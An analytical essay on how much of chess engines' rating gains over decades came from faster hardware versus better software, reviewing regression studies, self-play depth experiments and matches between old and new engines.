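Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has developed a way to rate players without using the results of their games. A strong engine scores the moves available in each position a player faced, and comparing those scores with the moves played shows how far the player tends to fall short of the best move. Regan fits a statistical model to the games of humans with known Elo ratings, and the model then converts a pattern of errors into a rating. Players need not have met anyone else on the scale, so the method could in principle rate the Super Constellation and Stockfish 19 on the same scale without relying on the long chain of opponents between them.

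The method works best when the engine doing the analysis is much stronger than the player, which is easy to arrange for a club player or a chess computer from 1984. No much stronger engine exists to analyse the best engines of the day, and one that shares their code will tend to rate their moves highly, including some bad ones. The model also has to account for how difficult each choice was, because a player who steers for quiet positions has fewer chances to go wrong than one who seeks complications.

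Human ratings also stop at 2882, so a modern engine's rating beyond that point depends on the curve the analyst chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players rated 2000 lose an average of 0.20 pawns per move, players rated 2800 lose 0.10, and an engine loses 0.02. A straight line through the two human values gives the engine a rating of 3440. If errors instead halve with every 800 points, which fits the same two values, the engine's rating is about 4660.

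In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, two posters used different functions to relate human and engine ratings. The poster nimh used power functions because they fitted the data best. Kai Laskos had used a straight line, but he conceded that it probably did not hold for the top engines.

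## Statistical estimates from the historical record

Rating lists show how much engines have improved in total. Two studies have tried to divide that gain between hardware and software using only historical data. Grace estimated how much of the gain came from faster computers and attributed the rest to software, which gave about half to each. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to ratings and computing power and concluded that computing power explains 88 percent.

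### Subtracting the hardware effect

Grace put total progress at about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades before 2013. Other estimates are a little lower. She cites L. Stephen Coles, who in 1994 calculated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960. Moravec's chart in *ROBOT* (1998) rises from a rating of 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses Luke Muehlhauser's compilation, in which the ratings of the best engines rise from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, or about 38 points a year. The paper calls this rise "strikingly linear" but says that progress is hard to analyze in detail because so many factors contributed.

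To divide the total improvement between hardware and software, Grace looked for published estimates of how much a doubling in hardware speed improves play. According to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she then attributed to software all the improvement that Moore's law did not explain. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Any error in the estimated gain per doubling, or in the pace of the doublings, therefore changes software's share.

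David Levy and Monty Newborn wrote in 1991 that a sixfold increase in speed lets an engine search one ply deeper. They took each ply to be worth about 200 points, the figure from Ken Thompson's matches of Belle against itself. Together, these estimates imply that doubling an engine's speed adds 77 points. Looking for support in the historical record, Levy and Newborn found that the best programs between 1978 and 1989 had gained about 200 points for every extra ply that faster hardware gave them.

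Grace objected that if an extra ply is worth 200 points with the program unchanged, and ratings rose by only 200 points per ply, then eleven years of programming added roughly nothing, which she found implausible. The best programs were also rated above 2000 for most of the period, and Belle had gained less from each ply above that level. Levy and Newborn had used the historical rise to confirm the 200-point value for search depth alone, but the rise also includes any gains from better programming. It is therefore evidence against that value, at least for those years.

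The following table shows how much depends on the value of a doubling. It assumes total progress of 50 points a year and two rates of hardware improvement, Hyatt's ten doublings in fifteen years and a slower one:

| Value of one doubling | Software's share if speed doubles every 18 months | Software's share if speed doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 77 Elo, from Levy and Newborn | −3% | 23% |
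| 60 Elo, a rule of thumb from chess forums that Grace quotes | 20% | 40% |
| 30 Elo, the most that Grace attributed to the doubled clock speed on the Swedish list in 2008 | 60% | 70% |

For an even split between hardware and software, a doubling must have added an average of 37 points at the faster rate or 50 at the slower. Both figures are plausible, since the gain per doubling probably fell as engines got stronger, but nobody had measured the average over four decades. Grace calls the estimates very noisy and says only that they are consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress. They are also consistent with many other splits. Her figure of half is a reasonable central guess, and AI Impacts repeats it unchanged, but it is not a measurement.

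### Fitting a line to 31 programs

Thompson and colleagues did not need to assume a value for a doubling. They collected the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the computing power of each, measured in positions searched per second. Then they fitted a straight line to the ratings and the logarithm of computing power:

Elo = constant + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

Each tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. The fitted line has an R-squared of 0.88, meaning that it accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings across the 31 programs. Thompson and colleagues conclude from this that computing power explains 88 percent of the improvement and that everything else, including better programs, explains the other 12 percent.

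The study applied the same approach to Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and MIT News reported that computing power can explain 49 to 94 percent of the improvements. MIT News described the study as a working paper in June 2022, and no journal version appears to have followed.

A simple piece of growth accounting seems to back up the chess result. In the data, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by 38 percent a year. A rise of 38 percent is 0.14 orders of magnitude, because log₁₀(1.38) = 0.14. Multiplying by the slope gives

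0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 Elo points a year

which is 90 percent of 37.6. Fewer than four points a year remain for better software.

The slope comes from the same ratings and speeds, so this is not a second piece of evidence. When two quantities both climb steadily, a line fitted to them has a slope close to the ratio of their growth rates, here 37.6/0.14, or 269. Multiplying the slope by the growth in computing power then returns nearly all the progress, whatever caused it. Moravec's chart, for example, shows a gain of about 1,900 points alongside a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, or 271 points per tenfold increase. Moravec thought speed mattered most, but he credited part of the gain to good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. The 271 points include the effects of these improvements as well as speed.

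An estimate of four points a year for software is also hard to reconcile with actual games. On equal hardware, Crafty gained 24 points a year between 1995 and 2010, and the best engines on CCRL's list gained 37 a year between 2006 and 2013. These periods may have been unusually good for software, and the Crafty comparison used a modern computer, which favored the newer version. Even so, both figures are at least six times the regression's remainder.

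### A record in which software did half the work

The gap has a simple explanation. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so the programs with the most computing power also had the best software. A regression that includes only computing power cannot tell the two apart, and the slope absorbs the software gains. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If both inputs grow steadily, the fitted slope is roughly

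true hardware effect + (software points per year)/(orders of magnitude of computing power per year)

A slope of 242 could therefore mean that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points and software contributed nothing. It could equally mean that a tenfold increase adds 121 points and software added 17 points a year, since 17/0.14 is also about 121. It could even mean that computing power adds nothing and software added 34 points a year.

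Here is an invented record of seven programs, ten years apart. Each tenfold increase in computing power is worth exactly 120 points. Software adds the same total, 960 points, in uneven steps:

| Year | Computing power, in orders of magnitude above 1957 | Points from hardware | Points from software | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| 1967 | 1.6 | 192 | 100 | 1292 |
| 1977 | 2.4 | 288 | 310 | 1598 |
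| 1987 | 4.0 | 480 | 530 | 2010 |
| 1997 | 5.6 | 672 | 660 | 2332 |
| 2007 | 6.4 | 768 | 770 | 2538 |
| 2017 | 8.0 | 960 | 960 | 2920 |

A line fitted to the ratings and computing power has a slope of 244, twice the true value, and an R-squared of 0.996. Computing power produced half of the progress, but someone who read R-squared as a causal share would attribute 99.6 percent to it.

If the same person fitted the ratings to the software points instead, R-squared would again be above 0.99, and the two supposed shares would add up to almost 200 percent. Values of R-squared from separate regressions can total more than 100 percent because they aren't shares of a cause. Each measures only how closely one quantity follows another. Any steadily rising quantity, including the calendar year, would also give a high R-squared here. The 0.88 for the real programs means that a straight line describes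 the record well, but it doesn't measure how far ratings would have risen if programmers had stopped work in 1957.

### Software inside the measure of speed

The number of positions an engine searches per second also depends partly on its software. Regan gives the example of bitboards, which record the squares occupied by each kind of piece as a single 64-bit number. With them, an engine on a 64-bit processor can update a rook's range along a row in two machine cycles, whereas older programs stepped through the squares of an array. The regression counts all of the resulting speed as computing power, although some of it comes from the 64-bit chip and some from the programmer's choice to use bitboards, which people had discussed since the late 1950s.

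NNUE made Stockfish slower but stronger, which in data like these looks like a loss of computing power and a gain in strength. The errors therefore bias the slope in both directions, and their net effect is unknown. Measuring computing power in operations per second would remove this problem but not the omitted-variable bias, because processors and programs improved together.

### The defence from experiments

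Thompson and colleagues knew that a correlation can mislead, and they defend their estimate by citing experiments in computer chess that show more computing power causes better play. These experiments rule out the possibility that computing power has no effect, but that was never in much doubt. To justify the 88 percent, they would have to show that an unchanged program gains about 242 points from a tenfold increase in computing power, across the range from the weak programs of 1957 to the engines of 2019.

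The regression's 73 points per doubling is close to some values for unchanged programs, such as SSDF's 70 and Hyatt's 80 for the old version of Crafty, and to the 77 that follows from Levy and Newborn's assumptions. This agreement is the best support for the 88 percent and deserves some weight. If a doubling had been worth that much throughout, computing power would account for most of the 37.6 points a year. However, those values belong to particular programs at particular speeds and can't be extended to the whole record. The Belle matches already showed the gains shrinking above 2000, whereas a single straight line assumes that a doubling is worth as much to an engine rated 3400 as to one rated 1400.

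A test in the appendix to their paper comes closer to addressing the problem. It uses first differences, regressing the change in rating from one observation to the next on the change in the logarithm of computing power, rather than comparing levels. If software improves steadily, it adds about the same amount to every step, and the regression's constant term captures that amount. The slope then depends on whether ratings rose more when computing power rose more. In the invented record above, where the software steps are unrelated to the size of the hardware steps, this method recovers the true 120 points exactly.

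For the real chess data, the two regressions look like this:

| | Levels | First differences |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 82 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 93 |
| R-squared | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The estimate of 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power has a standard error of 55, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to 201, which includes zero and excludes 242. At 93 points, computing power would account for 13 of the 37.6 points a year, or 35 percent. That happens to fall within the 30 to 50 percent that *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found for 2013 to 2021 by running two versions of Stockfish at different speeds.

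The agreement could easily be a coincidence. First differences magnify errors in the data, because a misjudged rating or speed matters much more in a single step than in a rise over sixty years, and errors in computing power bias the slope toward zero. The true effect may therefore be well above 93. The two regressions also use different numbers of observations, so some of the difference between their estimates may come from the sample. Still, removing the common upward trend makes the link between computing power and strength much weaker, as one would expect if the trend had inflated the estimate of 242.

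Thompson and colleagues also add a caveat about chess after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Until then, according to Regan, the best chess computers, from Belle to Deep Blue, carried out board operations directly in hardware. Later leading engines ran on ordinary computers. These later years are especially useful for separating the effects of hardware and software, because switching from special circuits to a PC can reduce the number of positions searched per second while the programs keep improving. A line fitted to the whole period from 1957 averages over this change.

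### A later estimate from Stockfish

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho take a different approach in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They do not divide past progress between hardware and software. They ask how quickly research effort produces better software, using 255 estimates of Stockfish's strength over time. They convert each rating gain into a gain in efficiency with the formula

efficiency factor = exp(rating gain/142.987)

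The constant comes from the Stockfish project's measurements of how much strength an engine gains from extra speed, and it equates a doubling of speed with 99 points. At that rate, a software gain of 300 points is equivalent to a computer about 8 times faster. At Don's 60 points per doubling, the same gain is equivalent to one 32 times faster. The formula uses the same rate at every strength, which is correct only if old and new versions gain equally from speed.

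The study measures research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network on which volunteers' computers play games between trial versions of Stockfish. It fits an equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which efficiency grows faster with more research effort and more slowly as the software gets better. The estimated returns to research are 0.825, so in the long run each doubling of research effort yields about 0.8 of a doubling in efficiency. The switch to NNUE produced a sudden jump in the data, which a smooth equation cannot predict.

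The choice of input also matters for the older estimates. A test on Fishtest consists of thousands of games, so Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho are measuring research effort largely in computing power. The Stockfish project uses this development compute before a user starts the engine. Neither Grace nor Thompson and colleagues count it as hardware, because both consider only the computer that runs the finished program. Some of the progress they attribute to software was therefore possible only because volunteers had fast computers for testing.

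## How much strength one engine gains from running faster

Since around 1980, experimenters have measured the value of hardware directly by playing an engine against a copy of itself that is allowed to search deeper, think longer or visit more nodes. In their results, the gain from doubling computing power ranges from fewer than 15 rating points to more than 300.

### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, published the first such results in 1982. He matched versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Thompson ran 20-game matches at depths from 3 to 8 plies, and that each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In 1983 Condon and Thompson played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other, again for 20 games each, and the average gain per ply was 217 points.

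The gains were not constant. The 200 points per ply that Levy and Newborn used held only between ratings of 1400 and 2000, according to Grace, and Belle reached 2000 at about seven plies. Dividing by the cost of a ply gives the 77 points per doubling that their estimates imply. Six times the work is log₂(6) = 2.58 doublings, and

200/2.58 ≈ 77 points per doubling

Thompson used a round figure of 100 points per doubling. He assumed a branching factor of 5.5, or 2.46 doublings per ply, and a gain of about 250 points per ply. Belle's results are therefore compatible with a gain of 77 to 100 points per doubling at ratings below 2000, and a smaller gain at higher ratings.

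In 1985 Monty Newborn extended the range of search depths studied, without playing any games. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded when its preferred move changed, assuming that the later choice was better. His data closely matched Thompson's match results, and Grace describes a similar slowing of the gains at the greater depths. There is no record of how fast the gains declined. In a 2005 interview Thompson said the curve had to flatten eventually, but Belle was still on the steep part, so he couldn't tell where.

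### The dispute over diminishing returns

Almost everyone expected each extra ply to be worth less than the one before. For nearly two decades the experiments failed to show it clearly. Heinz collected the published ones:

| Year | Program | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling of time |
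| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | about 200 per ply |

Some of these showed signs of a decline after about six plies. Zugzwang showed no decline over nine successive doublings, and The Turk's advantage from an extra ply grew from six plies onward.

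*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that the benefit of searching deeper does decline in chess, but that the many errors programs still made at depths up to nine plies hid the decline. Extra plies brought shrinking benefits in checkers and Othello, while in chess the deeper program kept scoring roughly 80 percent. A companion paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997), called the apparently linear gain in chess misleading.

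An invented example shows how errors could hide a decline. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves, the first serious error loses it, and a game without errors is a draw. The deeper engine always makes half as many errors as the shallower one:

| Share of moves on which the shallower engine errs | Drawn games | Deeper engine's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | almost none | 67% | 120 |
| 1% | 41% | 60% | 70 |
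| 0.25% | 80% | 53% | 23 |

While errors are common, every game contains at least one, and an engine gains about 120 points each time it halves its error rate. The gain shrinks only once many games contain no errors. Longer games delay this because they give the engines more chances to make one. Junghanns and colleagues also thought that the unusual length of self-play games helped to hide the shrinking gain.

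Heinz was not convinced that they had proved it. He did not trust the earlier evidence for constant gains either, because the matches were too short. If the deeper version scores 15 points in 20 games, the best estimate of its lead is 191 rating points, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 42 to 478. With the same percentage score over 3,000 games, the interval is 177 to 206. Heinz concluded that none of the experiments in the table could measure a difference between one ply and the next, and that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

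He then played them. His engine was Fritz 6, a leading commercial program that anyone could buy, so that others could repeat the test. Both sides used the same 32-megabyte hash table, and each opening served for two games with colors reversed. The memo of 2000 reports seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games. Heinz later brought every match up to 3,000, and Haworth, in *Self-Play*, published the completed results in 2003. The last column below is calculated from the wins and losses alone:

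| Depths in plies | Wins for the deeper side | Draws | Losses | Rating gap | Gap if draws are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 | 254 |
| 10 against 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 | 250 |
| 11 against 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 | 202 |
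| 12 against 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 | 193 |

The value of a ply fell by about half. From the shorter matches, Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that a ply was worth less at depths of 9 to 12 than at 6 to 8, though he could not rule out constant gains within either range. Haworth found this analysis too cautious because it treated each draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the random variation in a match. With draws handled properly, Haworth was more than 99.9 percent confident that the value of a ply declined from each match to the one two plies deeper.

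Draws explain much of this decline. Up to ten plies, the deeper version won at least four games for every one it lost, and its rating lead shrank only because more games were drawn. In the last two matches the ratio dropped to about three to one, which draws can't explain, so the extra ply itself had become less useful. Neither Heinz nor Haworth could say why the deeper side's losses stayed near 11 percent throughout.

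It is also uncertain how the 84 points at the bottom of the table translate into gains from faster hardware. Fritz searched to a nominal depth, with pruning and extensions of promising lines switched on, so its plies were not equivalent to Belle's. If the last ply took six times the work, 84 points per ply is 32 points per doubling of speed, and if it took three times the work, it is 53. Ed Schröder, who also ran depth experiments with his engine ProDeo, put its branching factor at about 2, which would make one extra ply equivalent to one doubling of speed.

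The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page records an objection to using a one-ply difference at every depth. The objection is that six plies is 20 percent deeper than five, so a 10-ply search should be compared with a 12-ply search. That may be right for studying what depth is worth, but not for studying hardware, because at a fixed branching factor the same speedup adds the same number of plies at any depth. Adding two plies would take the square of the speedup needed to add one.

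### How often a deeper search changes the move

With Newborn's 1985 method, researchers could search deeper than they could in matches. In 1997 he and Robert Hyatt had Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 to 14 plies, each new ply changed the preferred move in about 15 to 17 percent of positions, and the rate hardly declined with depth. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own engine, DarkThought, and found a rate of 16 percent at 11 to 14 plies. In his later searches to 16 plies, the rate was still about 15 percent.

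These figures seemed to contradict diminishing returns. However, 16 percent of the 343 positions that Heinz used is only 55 positions, so each figure has a margin of about four percentage points. A slow decline would be hard to see. A change of move is also not always a new idea. As Heinz explains in *Experimental Results*, DarkThought also recorded whether the new choice was "fresh", meaning that the engine had never preferred it at any smaller depth. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, gives the counts for 106 of the positions. Averaged over four depths at a time, they are:

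| Depth in plies | DarkThought changed its move | To a fresh move | Crafty changed its move | To a fresh move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 38% | 23% | 36% | 22% |
| 7 to 10 | 24% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 11 to 14 | 17% | 5% | 20% | 7% |

By 11 to 14 plies, both engines were finding a fresh move in only about one position in sixteen. Part of the fall is automatic, since a move an engine has already preferred can't be fresh again. When an engine returned to an earlier choice, it was often the move it had preferred two plies before. A search that ends with the engine's own move tends to give it a better score than one that ends with the opponent's, so the preferred move can flip as the depth alternates between odd and even. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*, found far fewer of these flips when less material was left on the board.

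The method's larger weakness is that it doesn't measure how much better the new move is. If two moves both hold a draw, switching between them gains nothing. In 2007, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko ran a much bigger study, using more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and three engines, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends on the value of the position and the quality of the engine's evaluation function. There is therefore probably no universal rate at which deeper searches stop changing moves, since any average depends on the positions tested and the evaluation function used.

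### Twelve halvings of Stockfish 8

The longest published series of speed tests on a recent engine starts at high speed and works downward. In 2021 hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong, repeatedly halved the computing power of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. CCRL had rated it at 3302 with 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Athlon. At 777,000 nodes per second and 22.5 seconds per move, it searched 17.5 million nodes per move. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* explains that hippke's faster computer could match that with 90 seconds for 40 moves. Stockfish with 90 seconds then played Stockfish with 45 seconds, and hippke kept halving the time from there.

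Halving the engine's nodes per move twelve times, down to 4,300, lowered its rating by 1,399 points. The losses, in order, were 14, 20, 28, 35, 108, 67, 53, 175, 86, 277, 201 and 335. Each loss was measured in self-play, so the total may be inflated.

These numbers are noisy. The first match had only 100 games, so the margin of error on the 14 points is nearly 70 in either direction if draws are ignored, and would still be about 30 if four games in five were drawn. In the second half of the ladder, hippke used 1,000 games per match. Sampling error there should be no more than about 30 points per rung, which is too little to explain a jump from 86 to 277. If hippke ran every match by time, the last version had about 22 milliseconds for 40 moves, and small delays in the computer could have affected the results a great deal.

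A similar ladder for Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, is much smoother. The losses rise at every halving, from 79 points at 4 million nodes per move to 303 at 4,000. The two engines compare as follows over nearly the same range, with the nodes rounded:

| Nodes per move | Halvings | Stockfish 8 lost | Houdini 3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million to 1 million | 2 | 63 | 172 |
| 1 million to 65,000 | 4 | 403 | 541 |
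| 65,000 to 4,000 | 4 | 899 | 904 |

At the low end they agree almost exactly, at about 225 points per halving. Toward the high end they diverge, and Stockfish 8 seems to flatten much earlier. A reader of the post asked whether Stockfish's developers had optimized it for small amounts of hardware. hippke replied that developers mostly test in fast games with a few million nodes per move, that competitions run far longer, and that nobody tunes an engine for fewer nodes. The steepness at the low end may therefore be partly due to running a program well outside the conditions it was written for.

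The gain from extra speed at the top of hippke's ladder may be larger than the ladder shows. The Stockfish project played 1,000 games between two identical copies of its engine, one with a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move and the other with eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew the rest, a lead of 218 points (plus or minus 16), or 73 per doubling. At roughly a million nodes per second, the test covers about the same range as the top three rungs of hippke's ladder, which add up to only 62 points. The gap may come from the engine versions, which probably differed, or from the openings. The sample command in hippke's post names no file of openings. If the matches ran that way, every game began from the normal starting position, where strong engines draw very often.

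### The same doubling from different openings

The project's more recent tests show how much openings can matter. It gave Stockfish 14 more and more time against Stockfish 17, whose time stayed fixed, and repeated the series with unbalanced and balanced openings. The points that version 14 gained from each doubling can be worked out from the results:

| Time for version 14 | Time for version 17 | Gain per doubling, unbalanced openings | Gain per doubling, balanced openings |
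|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 62 | 49 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 10 seconds | 59 | 26 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 1 minute | 38 | 26 |
| 4 to 8 minutes | 1 minute | 42 | 12 |

Both engines also received a small increment for each move, in proportion to their time. Each score comes from about 70,000 games, so sampling error is small. For the same program at the same speed, the last doubling was worth 42 points from unbalanced openings and 12 from balanced ones. When version 14 had four minutes, 87 percent of game pairs from the balanced openings were tied, which left little room for extra time to affect the score. Unbalanced openings put one side close to losing from the start, so a small improvement decides more games.

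The gains fell with longer thinking times under both conditions, but far more steeply from balanced openings, so part of the flattening in older experiments comes from the test itself. Some of the flattening is probably real, though, because an engine that already finds a good enough move in most positions has fewer decisions left to improve.

Perfect play ultimately limits how much an engine can gain from running faster. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that chess is a draw if neither side errs. If so, no amount of extra computing power can win from the starting position against an engine that never errs, and doubling computing power at that level gains nothing. Haworth left open whether the score of the side that searches deeper falls all the way to 50 percent as depth increases. No experiment has come close to the depths needed to find out.

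### Why one value per doubling cannot serve for every era

The number of rating points an engine gains from doubling its speed depends on the engine, the machine and the time limit. The Stockfish project found that making one version 16 percent faster added 32 points in ten-second games and 21 points in one-minute games, or about 150 and 97 points per doubling on the same day. Forum posters have long treated the gain as a number that changes with time, but the date matters only because it stands for a particular combination of these conditions. In the thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Kai Laskos put the gain at around 70 points per doubling and predicted that it would fall to 50 by 2017.

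Even today, an engine that searches very little can gain a lot of strength from searching more. Alsakka (2026) tested a small neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one simulated line of play at a time. Against a ladder of Stockfish opponents, the network was rated 2448 without any search and 2734 with 800 simulations per move. Each further doubling added about 55 points, with no sign of the gain shrinking up to 12,800 simulations. These are the developer's own figures for one small network, so they are weak evidence of how much Stockfish gains at millions of nodes.

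The speeds that hippke collected for Stockfish 8 on old computers show how far a single engine moves along its curve as machines improve. The last column gives the average loss per halving in the matching part of the ladder:

| Computer | Nodes per second | Nodes in 22.5 seconds | Points per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 22,500 | about 225 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 140,000 | about 100 |
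| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 2.9 million | about 24 |
| AMD 5950X (2021) | 71 million | 1.6 billion | beyond the ladder |

The 24 is probably too low, given the longer Stockfish test, but the direction is clear. Tests often give a figure near 70, as they did for SSDF and Hyatt, partly because people test engines at their normal speeds, and each generation of programs has had its own normal speed.

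Using that figure over a wider range can produce large errors. At 70 points per halving, Stockfish 8 should have lost 840 points over the twelve halvings, but it lost 1,399. The expected loss over any four halvings was 280 points, but the engine lost 97 over the four fastest and 899 over the four slowest. Someone who estimated software progress by subtracting 70 points for every doubling in speed would therefore credit software with about 180 points too few over the four fastest steps and about 620 too many over the four slowest.

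## Matches between old and new engines with the computing power varied

Matches in which an old engine gets more computing power than a new one can measure the compute-equivalent gain directly. When the engines come from different decades, the new one wins nearly every game at equal speed, so testers have to slow it down a great deal, speed the old one up, or both.

### A phone against a desktop

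In 2014 two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claimed that chess engines had not improved at all in ten years and that faster computers explained all of the rating gains. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested the claim by playing a new engine against an old one that ran on a much faster machine. Komodo 8, the leader on CCRL's list, ran on a 2013 LG smartphone, and Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, ran on a desktop PC with a quad-core i7 processor. Silver timed Komodo on both machines, and it took about 50 times as long on the phone to reach a depth of 20 plies.

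Each engine had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. They played three openings, once from each side, and Silver entered the moves by hand. Komodo won four games and drew two. The score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points, but six games are far too few to measure the lead. If the two sides had been equal, Komodo would have had a one in 16 chance of winning all four decisive games.

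Readers also questioned the factor of 50. One thought that phone processors were only 8 to 10 times slower than an i7, but another had timed chess engines on a phone and a desktop and found that the phone was 41 times slower. A better objection was that a program from 2006 might not use a modern processor efficiently. Silver had measured the speed difference with Komodo, and the difference for Shredder could have been smaller. The publisher, ChessBase, also sold Komodo 8, though it is hard to see how that could have affected the games.

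Kai Laskos ran larger tests the same month, in *Some fun with Komodo 8*. His old engine was Shredder 6, from about 2002. When both engines searched to a nominal depth of 10 plies, they were about equal, with Komodo scoring 48 percent in 100 games. But Komodo needed an average of 64,000 nodes to reach that depth, while Shredder needed 36 times as many, 2.33 million. Laskos estimated that Shredder also took twice as long per node, so it needed about 80 times as much computing time. Using the node rates from his next match, 370,000 per second for Komodo and 309,000 for Shredder, the ratio would be 44.

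In that match both engines had a minute per game plus 0.15 seconds per move, and Komodo scored 99.5 out of 100. This corresponds to a gap of 920 points, although that estimate depends on a single draw. A factor of 44 to 80 is about six doublings, so Shredder would have had to gain about 150 points from each doubling to close the gap, more than engines usually gain at those speeds. Komodo's advantage, measured in computing power, was therefore probably larger in the match than in the test at 10 plies, where it was playing much faster.

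Engines have continued to search fewer nodes to reach a given nominal depth. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, John Kominek found that Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10 played about as well as a copy of itself limited to 8,192 nodes per move.

### Stockfish on a computer from 1994

hippke, who built the halving ladder for Stockfish 8, also asked how slow a computer could be and still beat the human world champion with a modern program. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke played about 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older engines that served to calibrate the ratings. The aim was to measure hardware overhang, in which existing computers would suffice for much stronger play if the software were better.

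At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, about Garry Kasparov's level when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. A home computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor, which came out in 1994, could execute 70 million. A desktop PC running Stockfish 8 could therefore have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. The gap was smaller on the slower 386 machines, where no program could do very much.

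Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) performed less well than Stockfish 8 on slow processors. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing power for the same rating. Some Lc0 networks might not run on such a machine.

The dates in this first experiment could be off by up to two years, because hippke converted node counts into instructions per second and those into calendar years. In the 2021 revision, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke used speeds measured by running Stockfish on old PCs. This moved the date at which a PC could have matched Kasparov to 1997. Engines running on the PCs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006, so the overhang was still roughly ten years.

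However, the numbers in the revision give a date of about 1993, not 1997. On hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 has a rating of 2850 at about 83,000 nodes per move. At 22.5 seconds per move, the computer has to search 3,700 nodes per second, which lies between hippke's speeds for the 386 of 1989 and the Pentium of 1995. At the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, or 180 seconds per move, it needs to search only 460 nodes per second, and the 386 was already twice as fast.

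The figure of 83,000 nodes is uncertain, because hippke reached it by starting from a top rating of 3302 and subtracting one self-play result after another. If self-play inflation made those steps too large, the ratings at low node counts are too low, and Stockfish could reach 2850 with fewer nodes. hippke later compared Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which were 631 points apart in the project's self-tests but only 379 apart on CCRL's list. If every step were too large by the same ratio, Stockfish would need only 22,500 nodes.

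Draws have the opposite effect. If the top three steps were worth 218 points, as the Stockfish project measured, instead of 62, every lower rating would fall by 156 points and the requirement would rise to about 200,000 nodes.

*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021), based on more than 110,000 games, estimates that an engine needs fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to match a human champion, which is close to hippke's figure. The Stockfish team was much more cautious when it released version 11, estimating that the engine, on a modern four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. That means 0.18 seconds per move, or 1.4 million nodes at the 7.8 million per second that hippke gives for such a processor.

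The following table converts the estimates into dates by interpolating between hippke's speeds for the 386, the Pentium and the Pentium III of 1999:

| Basis | Nodes per move for a rating of 2850 | Nodes per second needed at 22.5 seconds per move | Nodes per second needed at 180 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| hippke's ladder | 83,000 | 3,700 (1993) | 460 (before 1989) |
| Ladder with smaller steps, to correct for self-play | 22,500 | 1,000 (1989) | 125 (before 1989) |
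| Ladder with the project's larger gain at the top | 200,000 | 8,900 (1995) | 1,100 (1989) |
| The Stockfish team's estimate for version 11 | 1.4 million | 62,000 (1998) | 7,800 (1995) |

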